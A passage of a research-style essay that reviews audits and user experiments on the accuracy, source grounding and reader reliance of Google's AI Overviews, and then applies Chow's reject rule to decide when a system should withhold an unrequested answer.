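| Planted content | The false football player | Count only independent sources, and consult an official list where one exists | Yes, if the score rises whenever several pages agree. |

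## How often are unsolicited answers wrong?

Four audits have estimated how often AI Overviews are wrong by running many Google searches and checking the overviews that appeared. In one, 9% of overviews gave the wrong answer to a short factual question. Another used health questions, each with an inaccurate or harmful claim that doctors had said to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made that claim.

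Some of the figures below measure accuracy, and others measure grounding, which is whether the cited source supports the answer. Grounding is easier to measure on a large scale because anyone can check it by reading the links, without knowing the right answer.

### Short questions with one right answer

At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI overviews on OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each question has one agreed answer, so a program can mark an overview right or wrong. Oumi ran the questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex searches, and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article.

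Some errors involved poor sources. Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The overview cited a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In other cases the source was fine. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, and then said there was no record of his induction.

Webb (2026) explains in the company's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, that Oumi could assess overviews from only 1,609 of the 4,326 searches in the Gemini 3 round. For each search, an overview had to appear and Oumi had to find the exact passages it linked to. Webb doesn't report how many of the other 2,717 searches failed for each reason. The 9% is therefore a selective risk, the error rate among answers that Google chose to show, and we have no matching figure for coverage, the share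 of searches where Google showed an answer.

Of the 1,609 overviews, 630 (39%) were correct and had support for every claim. Another 842 (52%) were correct but contained at least one claim that the linked passages didn't support. That claim could be something other than the answer, because Oumi judged only whether the answer was correct but checked the support for everything in the overview. For example, an overview could give the right year for the museum's opening and add an unsupported remark about the building.

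The newspaper reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. According to Webb's figures, this comparison covers only the 158 searches with usable overviews from both rounds, and the percentages are shares of all 158 overviews, including the incorrect ones. Among correct overviews, the share without full support rose from about 42% to 60%, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance, even in a small sample. Accuracy on the same searches rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of only about eight answers.

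A new model can therefore make overviews harder to verify without making them less accurate, and results for one version may not hold for the next. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google started using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest overview questions on November 12, 2026. Google's announcement, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026), describes the change as worldwide. All four audits collected their data before the change, and there appears to be no public audit of overviews written by Gemini 4.

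### Testing the objections to Oumi's figures

Google's spokesman said the study "has serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Other critics questioned whether one AI could reliably grade another's answers.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,218 varied questions and then checked the official answers against other sources. They removed 145 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, corrected some others, and accepted a range of values for numerical answers. These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without search from 54.0 to 58.4 out of 100.

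Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the original and cleaned versions differ by about three points. But that comparison understates the effect of the repairs, because Haas and colleagues then removed another 73 questions that were easy for leading models, which brought the score back down to 55.6.

The 4.4-point rise is a better guide, and it matters more for overviews than for a model that gets nearly half the questions wrong. If faulty official answers also lowered the overviews' score by 4.4 points, their true error rate would be about 5% instead of 9%. This estimate is rough. Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that several models got wrong, and those questions are more likely to have faulty official answers. On the other hand, a system that can search the web may find the true answer more often, and so lose more points when the official one is wrong.

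The objection about AI graders matters little for the accuracy figure, because OpenAI's GPT-5 only had to compare each overview's answer with a known one, such as a date or a name. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is harder, and Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, for that. Oumi found few mistakes when it checked the model by hand, but one check covered only 25 overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested an earlier, public version and found it stricter than people, rejecting 16 of the 67 statements that human coders considered supported. Oumi's grounding figures may therefore be too low, though HallOumi++ may be better than the earlier version.

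Google is right that the searches are unrepresentative. OpenAI designed the SimpleQA questions to challenge the leading models of the time, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that a question qualified only if at least one AI model failed it. Haas and colleagues point out that 119 of the questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

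So the 9% error rate on SimpleQA's obscure questions is not an estimate for everyday searches. *The New York Times* reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour by applying that rate to Google's five trillion searches a year. Everyday searches aren't always easier, though. Many are vague or have no single right answer, and SimpleQA has relatively few such questions. SimpleQA is still a useful test of when to abstain, because a cautious system should stay silent more often on obscure facts than on familiar ones.

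### Checking 98,020 claims against their sources

Xu and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews from their sample of trending searches. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview. The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited.

The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. Someone who read only the overview could not tell that a page it cited described the spacecraft looping around the Moon without entering orbit.

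Two limits of the method make the overviews look worse than they are. First, the researchers didn't collect the text of social media pages, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Second, only 48% of claims in the Climate category passed, but correct weather forecasts could have counted as unsupported, because Google takes temperatures from a live feed and the cited page may have changed by the time the researchers saved it.

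The checks also leniently counted loosely supported claims as supported, including an end time for the 2026 Oscars that a source had given for the 2025 ceremony. When people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, they agreed with 98, and the other two were too favorable to Google.

Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. The 58.1% is much closer to Oumi's result than the 11% is, because Oumi's headline figure is also a share of whole overviews, while the 11% is a share of individual claims.

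Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to how faithfully the overviews represented them. Choosing better sources should still help, because a faithful summary of a bad page is a bad answer, but it won't stop the model from misreporting those sources.

### Health questions

In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. For each question, doctors had written a rubric listing the points a good answer should make and the claims it should avoid. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded Google's AI overviews against these rubrics. In a check on other answers, its grades matched doctors' grades slightly more closely than the doctors' grades matched one another.

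To measure grounding, the researchers used the public version of HallOumi, which found support for 47.1% of the cited statements. They then corrected this figure for the model's strictness. In a sample of 100 statements checked by people, HallOumi recognised 76.1% of the supported statements (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of the unsupported ones (its specificity). The correction is:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

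= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements. Because people checked only 100 of them, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. The estimate leaves out factual statements that Google gave no citation for, which made up 20.8% of all text units in the overviews.

### Why 11% unsupported and 57% supported can both be sound

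The studies measured different things about the links, so the finding that 11% of claims are unsupported, and therefore 89% are supported, does not necessarily contradict the 57% figure.

| Study | What it checked | Where it looked for support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Individual facts | Every page cited anywhere in the overview | 89.0% |
| Webb (Oumi, Gemini 3) | Individual claims | Only the passages that the links pointed to | 67% |
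| Agnoli and colleagues | Paragraphs and bullet points | Only the pages cited for that paragraph or bullet point | 56.7% |

Suppose an overview says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach and links the sentence to a page about doses, while another page, cited two lines further down, discusses stomach irritation. Xu and colleagues would count the sentence as supported because their method checks whether any of the sources support it. Agnoli and colleagues would not, because their method checks whether readers will find the support on the page linked beside the sentence.

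The results also depend on how the studies divided the text. Xu and colleagues split an overview about the American football draft into 13 claims. Five of these each named one channel or app showing the event, and simple facts like these can raise the average. Agnoli and colleagues treated a whole paragraph as one statement and counted it as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were.

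The subject alone probably doesn't explain the gap. In Xu and colleagues' study, health claims were supported more often than claims in any other category (94.8%), although they came from only 74 searches. The HealthBench questions were much longer than typical searches, with a median of 31 words, and some combined several messages from a conversation. But when Agnoli and colleagues limited their analysis to single questions of 44 words or fewer, the uncorrected share rose only from 47.1% to 49.9%. Neither team tried the other's method on its own overviews, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the questions.

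### Grounded answers were no more accurate

The health overviews earned 38.2% of the available rubric points. They lost points for omissions as well as errors, so the other 61.8% is not an error rate. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for leaving something out. HealthBench was also a demanding test for short summaries because OpenAI designed it for chatbots, which tend to write slightly longer answers.

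The figure for harmful content is more worrying. For 2,065 of the overviews, the rubric listed at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% contained at least one such claim, which is about 458 overviews, or 13% of all those graded. The true share with a harmful error could be higher, because the rubrics covered only mistakes that doctors had anticipated.

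A more general check would have missed many of these errors. GPT-4.1 graded 861 overviews on whether they contained any factually incorrect information, and 93.4% passed. For some of the overviews that passed, the rubric also named a specific claim to avoid, and 28% of those overviews made such a claim.

An overview's grounding did not predict its score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, and 0.06 for the shorter questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for the others.

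Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The web pages may be out of date, the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or the system may write an answer first and look for matching citations afterwards. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The scoring may also contribute, because an overview loses points for omitting a warning, but a check of its citations can't detect the omission.

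In Oumi's test, grounding was somewhat related to accuracy. The linked passages supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and roughly half of those in incorrect ones. A source can confirm a date, but it can't show whether a paragraph of medical advice is complete. If Google withheld health overviews whenever their citations were weak, it would answer fewer searches, and Agnoli and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining answers would be hardly more accurate.

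Overviews without citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). A question counted as high-risk if it concerned a possible emergency or if an incomplete answer could omit something crucial to a health decision. Much of the difference seems to come from question length, since the rates among shorter questions were 7.5% for high-risk and 4.3% for low-risk.

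Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to turn off overviews when questions become too complex or risky. Their results support this for complexity, because overviews scored 76.7% on the simplest questions and 35.7% on the most complex. But overviews scored higher on high-risk questions than on low-risk ones, even when the researchers left out points for sending people to a doctor. In emergencies, 94.9% of overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency. These results don't show that errors are more common on risky questions, so the argument for silence there depends on how much harm an error could do.

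### Two answers on the same page

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had people rather than an AI judge the content of the answers. In April 2025, they ran 1,508 Google searches about baby care and pregnancy, drawn or adapted from real Bing searches. Overviews appeared for 84% of them. Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet for 322 searches, and the two were inconsistent with each other in about 33% of these cases.

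Only 1.8% of the pairs were direct opposites, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Another 18.7% gave different numbers, and 11.8% differed in other ways, such as in the severity they gave for a risk. For questions beginning with "when", 57.4% of pairs gave different numbers.

The 33% is how often a parent who reads both answers will find a conflict that the page doesn't resolve. It is not an error rate for overviews, because the snippet may be the one that is wrong, and two different age ranges may both reflect reasonable medical advice. Parents who read only the highlighted text would see more conflicts, in 40.7% of pairs.

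Only 11% of the overviews advised people to consult a health professional, compared with 7% of snippets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which searches need this advice. For example, a parent asking when babies start to smile may not need to see a doctor. The 94.9% referral rate for Agnoli and colleagues' emergency questions suggests that Google can include such advice where it matters most, although that study came 17 months later and used very different questions.

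### Were the withheld answers worse?

None of the audits establishes whether Google withholds the answers most likely to be wrong. To find out, researchers would need to know the accuracy of answers users never saw.

In the code of search results pages, Hu and colleagues found 157 AI overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the search, compared with about 1% of the visible overviews. Where a snippet also appeared, 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones.

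So in April 2025 Google was hiding overviews that were worse than average in at least two ways. The finding also shows that Google sometimes drafts an overview before deciding whether to show it. But the hidden overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, so Google may have been filtering out sensitive content rather than low-confidence answers. The researchers also couldn't examine overviews that Google never generated, or check whether the hidden ones were true.

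### Would readers have done better with the links?

The audits don't compare overviews with what people would have learned without them, a gap that The Decoder points out in Oumi's study. An overview that is right 91% of the time helps if the pages people would otherwise open lead them to the right answer 85% of the time, but does harm if those pages do so 97% of the time. Measuring the difference would require showing the overview to only some people and then testing what each group believed.

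Xu and colleagues gave the pages cited in overviews an average credibility score of 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.618 for all the links on the first page of results. But when they compared the overview's sources with only the first three links, the links scored slightly higher, 0.753 against 0.736. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five results were slightly better than the overview's sources on four of six quality measures, such as whether a page disclosed its funding, and about equal on the other two.

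People who usually open one of the first few links would therefore lose little in source quality if the overview disappeared. It is less certain that they would find the right answer, because they might misread the page or give up. In one case from *The New York Times*, the links were clearly better than the overview. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the overview was that there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death. Just below it was a *Daily Mail* article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

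## What do readers do with answers they did not ask for, and do warnings help?

Anyone who read past the overview about Hulk Hogan could have seen the mistake. A wrong answer does less harm to people who check it, so how sure a system should be before it answers depends partly on how often readers check. In a large field experiment, most searches with an AI Overview ended without the person opening any other website. Other experiments show that a warning about a particular answer can make people more careful. There is less reason to expect the general notices that Google and Apple use to have this effect.

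### Hiding overviews from real searchers

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American adults who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. The extension also randomly assigned them to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

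More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure if they had, so they are unlikely to have behaved differently because they guessed the study's purpose. The extension recorded which searches triggered an overview even when it hid the text, so Agarwal and Sen could compare similar searches with the overview shown and with it hidden.

The paper's June revision, summarised in Agarwal's *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), reports that overviews cut clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8% and increased searches that ended without such a click by 34.5%. The April draft has slightly different estimates but gives the underlying rates. With an overview, 72% of searches ended without a click, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups saw the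 same kind of page and behaved almost identically.

Nearly all of the effect on clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. Lower overviews had no measurable effect, although Google may choose that position for different kinds of search. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search below a top-placed overview and 0.23 without it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the first three links were slightly more credible on average than the overview's own sources, so overviews tend to draw people away from slightly better evidence.

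Links inside the overviews did little to make up for this. Agarwal and Sen report that these links received about 8% of all clicks. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) cites a second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, whose title reports the same two main findings: fewer referrals to publishers and no better experience for users.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes browsing data that 900 American adults shared for March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

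Pew did not control who saw a summary. Summaries appear more often on long searches and questions, and people might click less on those anyway. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and some results had probably changed by then. Agarwal and Sen avoided both problems through random assignment, and they still found a large effect.

It is less clear whether people are changing their habits as they get used to overviews. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* reports, citing the marketing-software company Semrush, that 38% of searches for terms that trigger overviews ended without a click in October 2025, down from more than 45% in January. People may have learned to click more, or Google may have started showing overviews for terms that already drew more clicks.

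### Satisfied readers can still be wrong

The 39.8% fall in clicks doesn't mean that people did 39.8% less checking. People who see no overview click to get an answer, while those who see one already have an answer and may click to check it or just to read more.

In the April figures, people opened a website after only 28% of searches with a visible overview. Some will have had other reasons for doing so, so they checked the overview this way less often than that. Some people may have compared the overview with the text under the links, which takes no click. But they don't seem to have checked by searching again, because both groups made about the same number of searches.

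At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants about their overall satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. Average scores were 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5, both with and without overviews. This is evidence against Google's claim that overviews make people more satisfied, at least for desktop use over two weeks.

Similar satisfaction doesn't show that both groups were equally well informed. Agarwal and Sen's registered plan for the study, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling, time and attitudes as outcomes, but doesn't include a test of what people believed. Someone who reads a wrong date and never notices has no reason to be dissatisfied. Overviews could also have corrected some mistaken beliefs without making anyone happier with Google.

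An earlier experiment shows how far satisfaction and accuracy can diverge. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space and length. Some used ordinary search and others an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI group took about half as long and did equally well on four routine choices.

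On the fifth choice, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with them folded down. Only 47% of the AI group chose the right car, compared with 93% of the others. Yet the AI group rated its results just as reliable as the others rated theirs, and rated its search experience much higher, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people still can't account for errors they haven't noticed when they rate the results.

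### How a summary changes opinions

A summary can also influence readers who have all the links in front of them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most pages also had a summary of those results by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

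On a six-point scale, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable after a summary of benefits than with no summary, and 0.40 points less favourable after a summary of harms. So people who saw the same links differed by almost 0.8 points on average, depending on which summary they read. The difference came from what the summaries selected and how they presented it. The summaries added no facts, and people spent no longer on the pages that had them.

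Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but both had an effect. An overview further down Google's page might therefore influence what people think even if, as Agarwal and Sen found, it doesn't change how often they click. Summaries of benefits were more persuasive to people who knew less about the topic, and those people are probably the most likely to search for it.

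The participants hadn't chosen the topic and couldn't click on the results to read further, so the experiment was less like a real search. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a typical overview changes opinions. It does show that a summary can change opinions by leaving information out, even when the page supports every sentence in the summary.

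### Stated trust and actual checking

Agarwal and Sen's participants reported only moderate trust in AI-generated information online, averaging about 3.4 out of 5 in January 2026. But those who reported high trust did not respond to overviews significantly differently from the others. Comfort with AI tools predicted behaviour better. Hiding the overviews raised clicks by about 0.28 per search among participants who were comfortable with AI, and by about 0.15 among the rest.

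Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether people trust an answer less because an AI wrote it. They gave 4,927 American adults answers taken from real overviews on public issues such as gun control and inflation. Some participants saw the information presented as AI search, and others saw it as ordinary search results. On average, participants trusted it slightly less when it was presented as AI search. This finding is less secure than the study's others because only its statistical significance changed when Li and Aral analysed the data differently.

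Adding references made people trust the AI answers more. Invented or broken links had the same effect as valid ones, even though participants could click on them. Many readers, then, seem to treat the presence of a source as evidence. That is risky, because the pages linked in Google's overviews often don't support the text.

People also overstate how much they check. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine whose answers included links. They reported that reading the linked sources themselves had informed 64% to 72% of their answers, but the software recorded a click on those links for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title, and one wrote that if the title agreed with the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer". A survey that asks people whether they check sources could therefore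 overestimate checking by about a factor of two.

### Do people check chatbots more?

One argument for holding unsolicited answers to a higher standard is that people check them less than answers they requested from a chatbot. A blog post published by the BMJ argues that most people who use Google for health information never chose to consult an AI, and now get a single answer where they once compared several sources. They may therefore check that answer less, but none of the researchers above tested this by comparing overview readers with people who had chosen a chatbot.

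Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group comes closest, but its results were in the opposite direction. These participants made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people who used Google as usual. About 70% of their searches ended without a click, compared with 60% for the usual Google group. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including follow-up questions, as one search.

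However, these people hadn't chosen a chatbot. The extension sent them to one for every search, even when they just wanted a website. Many left the study early or installed other software to get around the change, and those who stayed rated their searches between 2.9 and 3.2 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the results as exploratory. The results show how some people behave when a company makes a chatbot the default, which is different from opt-in chat.

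Li and Aral's experiment gives some indirect support to the idea that unsolicited answers get less scrutiny. People clicked more and spent longer on an answer when they knew an AI had written it. Chatbot users always know this, but someone glancing at a search page may not. But frequent users of AI trusted its answers more, and people with more trust spent less time evaluating them. People who choose a chatbot are likely to be frequent users, so they may be less careful than the average searcher.

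A direct test would give overview readers and chatbot users the same answers, some of them wrong, and record how many errors each group caught. Without such a test, providers can't assume that either group checks more. There is better evidence that overview readers rarely check, and this matters for the abstention threshold regardless of how often chatbot users check.

### Notices that appear on every answer

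In February 2026, Gregory found in *The Guardian* article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the part of the overview people see first had no health disclaimer. Readers had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text to find it. Google told them there, in smaller and lighter type, to consult a professional for medical advice and that AI responses may include mistakes.

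Google didn't dispute the placement, according to the reprint in the Irish Examiner, and replied that overviews often recommend medical attention in the summary itself "when appropriate". That advice is easier to see than the small print and depends on the topic, so it is more useful. But it is about how serious the health problem is, so an overview can include it without indicating that the dose it has just given is doubtful.

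Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, told the newspaper that the disclaimer should be the first thing people see, in the same size type as the rest. That would get it read more often. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, argued that disclaimers disrupt automatic trust and prompt people to think more critically. But even a prominent notice has a basic weakness if it is the same on every answer.

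Suppose that 9 of 100 overviews are wrong. A notice on all 100 doesn't help readers find the 9, and each overview still has a 9% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that the system instead hedges on only 15 overviews, and that these include 6 of the 9 wrong ones. A hedged overview then has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 3.5% for an unhedged one. Readers can check the 15 and leave the other 85 unchecked at much lower risk.

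Li and Aral tested one text, Google's own explanation of how AI Overviews work. On average it had no effect on trust, but it made people who had never used generative AI trust the answers more. The text described drawbacks as well as benefits, but it also said that using high-quality web results reduces inaccuracy. A blunter warning might work better, so the result mainly shows that telling people about a system's limits can reassure them.

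Apple's red warning about news summaries is blunter, and it could persuade some people not to turn them on. But anyone who turned them on and took the warning seriously would have to open every alert, which would remove the benefit of the summaries.

### Marking the doubtful part

Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second experiment with 120 people to see whether a more specific warning would help. Their AI tool, this time built on GPT-3, highlighted a measurement in red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. One group also saw measurements with a higher probability in green. On the task where the tool was likely to be wrong, 26% of people with no highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red highlighting and 58% of those with both colours.

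The improvement came mostly from people who saw a red number and searched again. Among people with highlighting who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the routine task, and 15 of 31 did on the misleading one. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did on each task. People with highlighting therefore did some extra checking when the answer was right and much more when it was wrong.

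The researchers made the highlighting unusually accurate by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the misleading task. As a result, the model's confidence was high when it was right and often low when it was wrong. A real system would highlight some correct facts and miss some errors. Even with this unusually accurate highlighting, more than 40% of the people who had it made the wrong choice.

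Li and Aral also tested highlighting. It lowered trust in the answers, especially when they highlighted only the doubtful passages rather than the confident ones too. People also clicked less and spent less time on the answer, so they seem to have dismissed it without checking whether it was right. The results may differ from Spatharioti and colleagues' because the tasks did. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants had to choose a car and could search again, while Li and Aral's only had to rate an answer that someone else had picked for them.

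A person who sees an unsolicited answer could be trying to find a safe dose, which gives them a reason to follow up a highlighted number. They could also have wanted a list of websites, in which case they may ignore the overview. This does no harm because the websites are still there.

Highlighting can also make people less critical. In an experiment on arithmetic and reading questions, *HoT* (2025) highlighted facts that supported the AI's answer. People checked answers about 15 seconds faster but became more likely to accept them. An overview that puts its key phrase in bold, as the liver-test overviews did with their numbers, might have a similar effect.

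### Hedging in words

Kim and colleagues studied hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they wanted. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly half.

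One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person or in a general form such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…". A fourth group had no AI answers. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | AI with "It's not clear, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
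| Participant's answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Participant did their own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. General hedges had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Small changes in wording also mattered in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), where people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". Kim and colleagues' participants were much less sensitive to hedges, perhaps because a full answer with links followed each one.

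The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. In real use, this caution could wear off, especially if the hedged answers kept turning out to be right.

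People may also treat an answer without a hedge as safe. Participants in the group with general hedges agreed with 84.7% of the answers that had none, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. The difference is small, and Kim and colleagues didn't test it. If it is real, a system that hedges on only some of its errors could make the unhedged ones more convincing.

First-person hedges also have a drawback for the provider, because people who saw them were less willing to use the system, with an average score of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25. General hedges didn't reduce willingness. A company that chose its wording to keep users coming back would therefore prefer general hedges, even though there is weaker evidence that they help users.

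Later work suggests that other cues can also help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations generally made people rely on the system more, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The finding about sources seems to conflict with Li and Aral's, but the two studies measured different things. Links can make an answer look more trustworthy and also let the minority of people who open them find mistakes.

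For unsolicited answers, the most relevant comparison in the table is with the group that had no AI. Those participants searched the web on their own, were right slightly more often than people who saw answers with first-person hedges, and spent about half a minute less on each question. The hedges undid most, but not all, of the damage from showing the answers.

Showing no answer worked so well because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than Google's overviews are on short factual questions. With a more accurate system, people who saw the answers would probably have done better than people who didn't, and random hedges might have led them to reject correct answers.

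## How sure should a system be before it answers unasked?

Kim and colleagues' participants were worse off with an AI that was right half the time than with no AI. At some higher accuracy, showing an answer and withholding it are equally good. Engineers learned to calculate that accuracy decades before chatbots, for machines that read printed characters, and the same calculation works for unsolicited answers. The calculation also helps test arguments for a stricter standard, because anyone making one has to justify changing a number in the formula or explain why the formula doesn't apply.

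### Chow's reject rule

A character-reading machine can mistake one letter for another. It can also reject a doubtful letter, which then goes through the scanner again or to a person. In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, derived a rule that rejects the fewest letters possible for a given error rate, and worked out its consequences in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

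The machine first estimates the probability of each possible character. It names the most probable one if that probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects. The value of t comes from three costs:

t = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

Suppose a correct reading carries no penalty, a manual check carries a penalty of 1 and an error carries a penalty of 10. Then t, the highest acceptable chance of error, is 0.1, so the machine should name a character only when its reading is at least 90% likely to be correct.

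Chow proved that the error rate among the accepted characters can't exceed t, which is 10% when the threshold is 90%. The rate is usually lower, because many accepted characters are more than 90% likely to be right. He also showed that raising the threshold slightly above 90% rejects about nine characters the machine would have read correctly for every error it prevents.

In one of Chow's examples, two kinds of pattern partly overlap. A machine that classifies every pattern gets 12.5% of them wrong. It can avoid all those errors by not classifying the patterns in the overlap, but those patterns make up 37.5% of the total, so it loses two right answers for each error it avoids.

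The rule assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues warn in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that the rule is no longer appropriate when a system has to estimate them from data, as a language model does. But the estimates don't have to be exact everywhere, because the system only has to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

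### Adding the fallback

The value of withholding an answer depends on what the user can fall back on. Chow's machine passed the characters it rejected to someone who could read them, but when a search engine withholds an AI answer, the searcher has to work out the answer from the links.

Suppose that a right answer is worth B to the reader, a wrong one does harm L, and the fallback is worth V. If the answer has probability p of being right, showing it is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. The system should answer when this is more than V:

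pB − (1 − p)L > V

p(B + L) > L + V

p > (L + V) / (B + L)

This is Chow's rule with losses of −B for a correct answer, L for an error and −V for abstaining. The table applies it with B set to 1. The values of B, L and V in this discussion are illustrative, because the evidence doesn't establish real ones.

| Situation | Value of fallback (V) | Threshold if an error does 3 times as much harm as a right answer does good (L = 3) | Threshold if it does 9 times as much (L = 9) |
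|---|---|---|---|
| Search page whose results mislead | −0.4 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Chatbot with no fallback | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Search page with good results | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Summary replacing a readable headline | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.99 |

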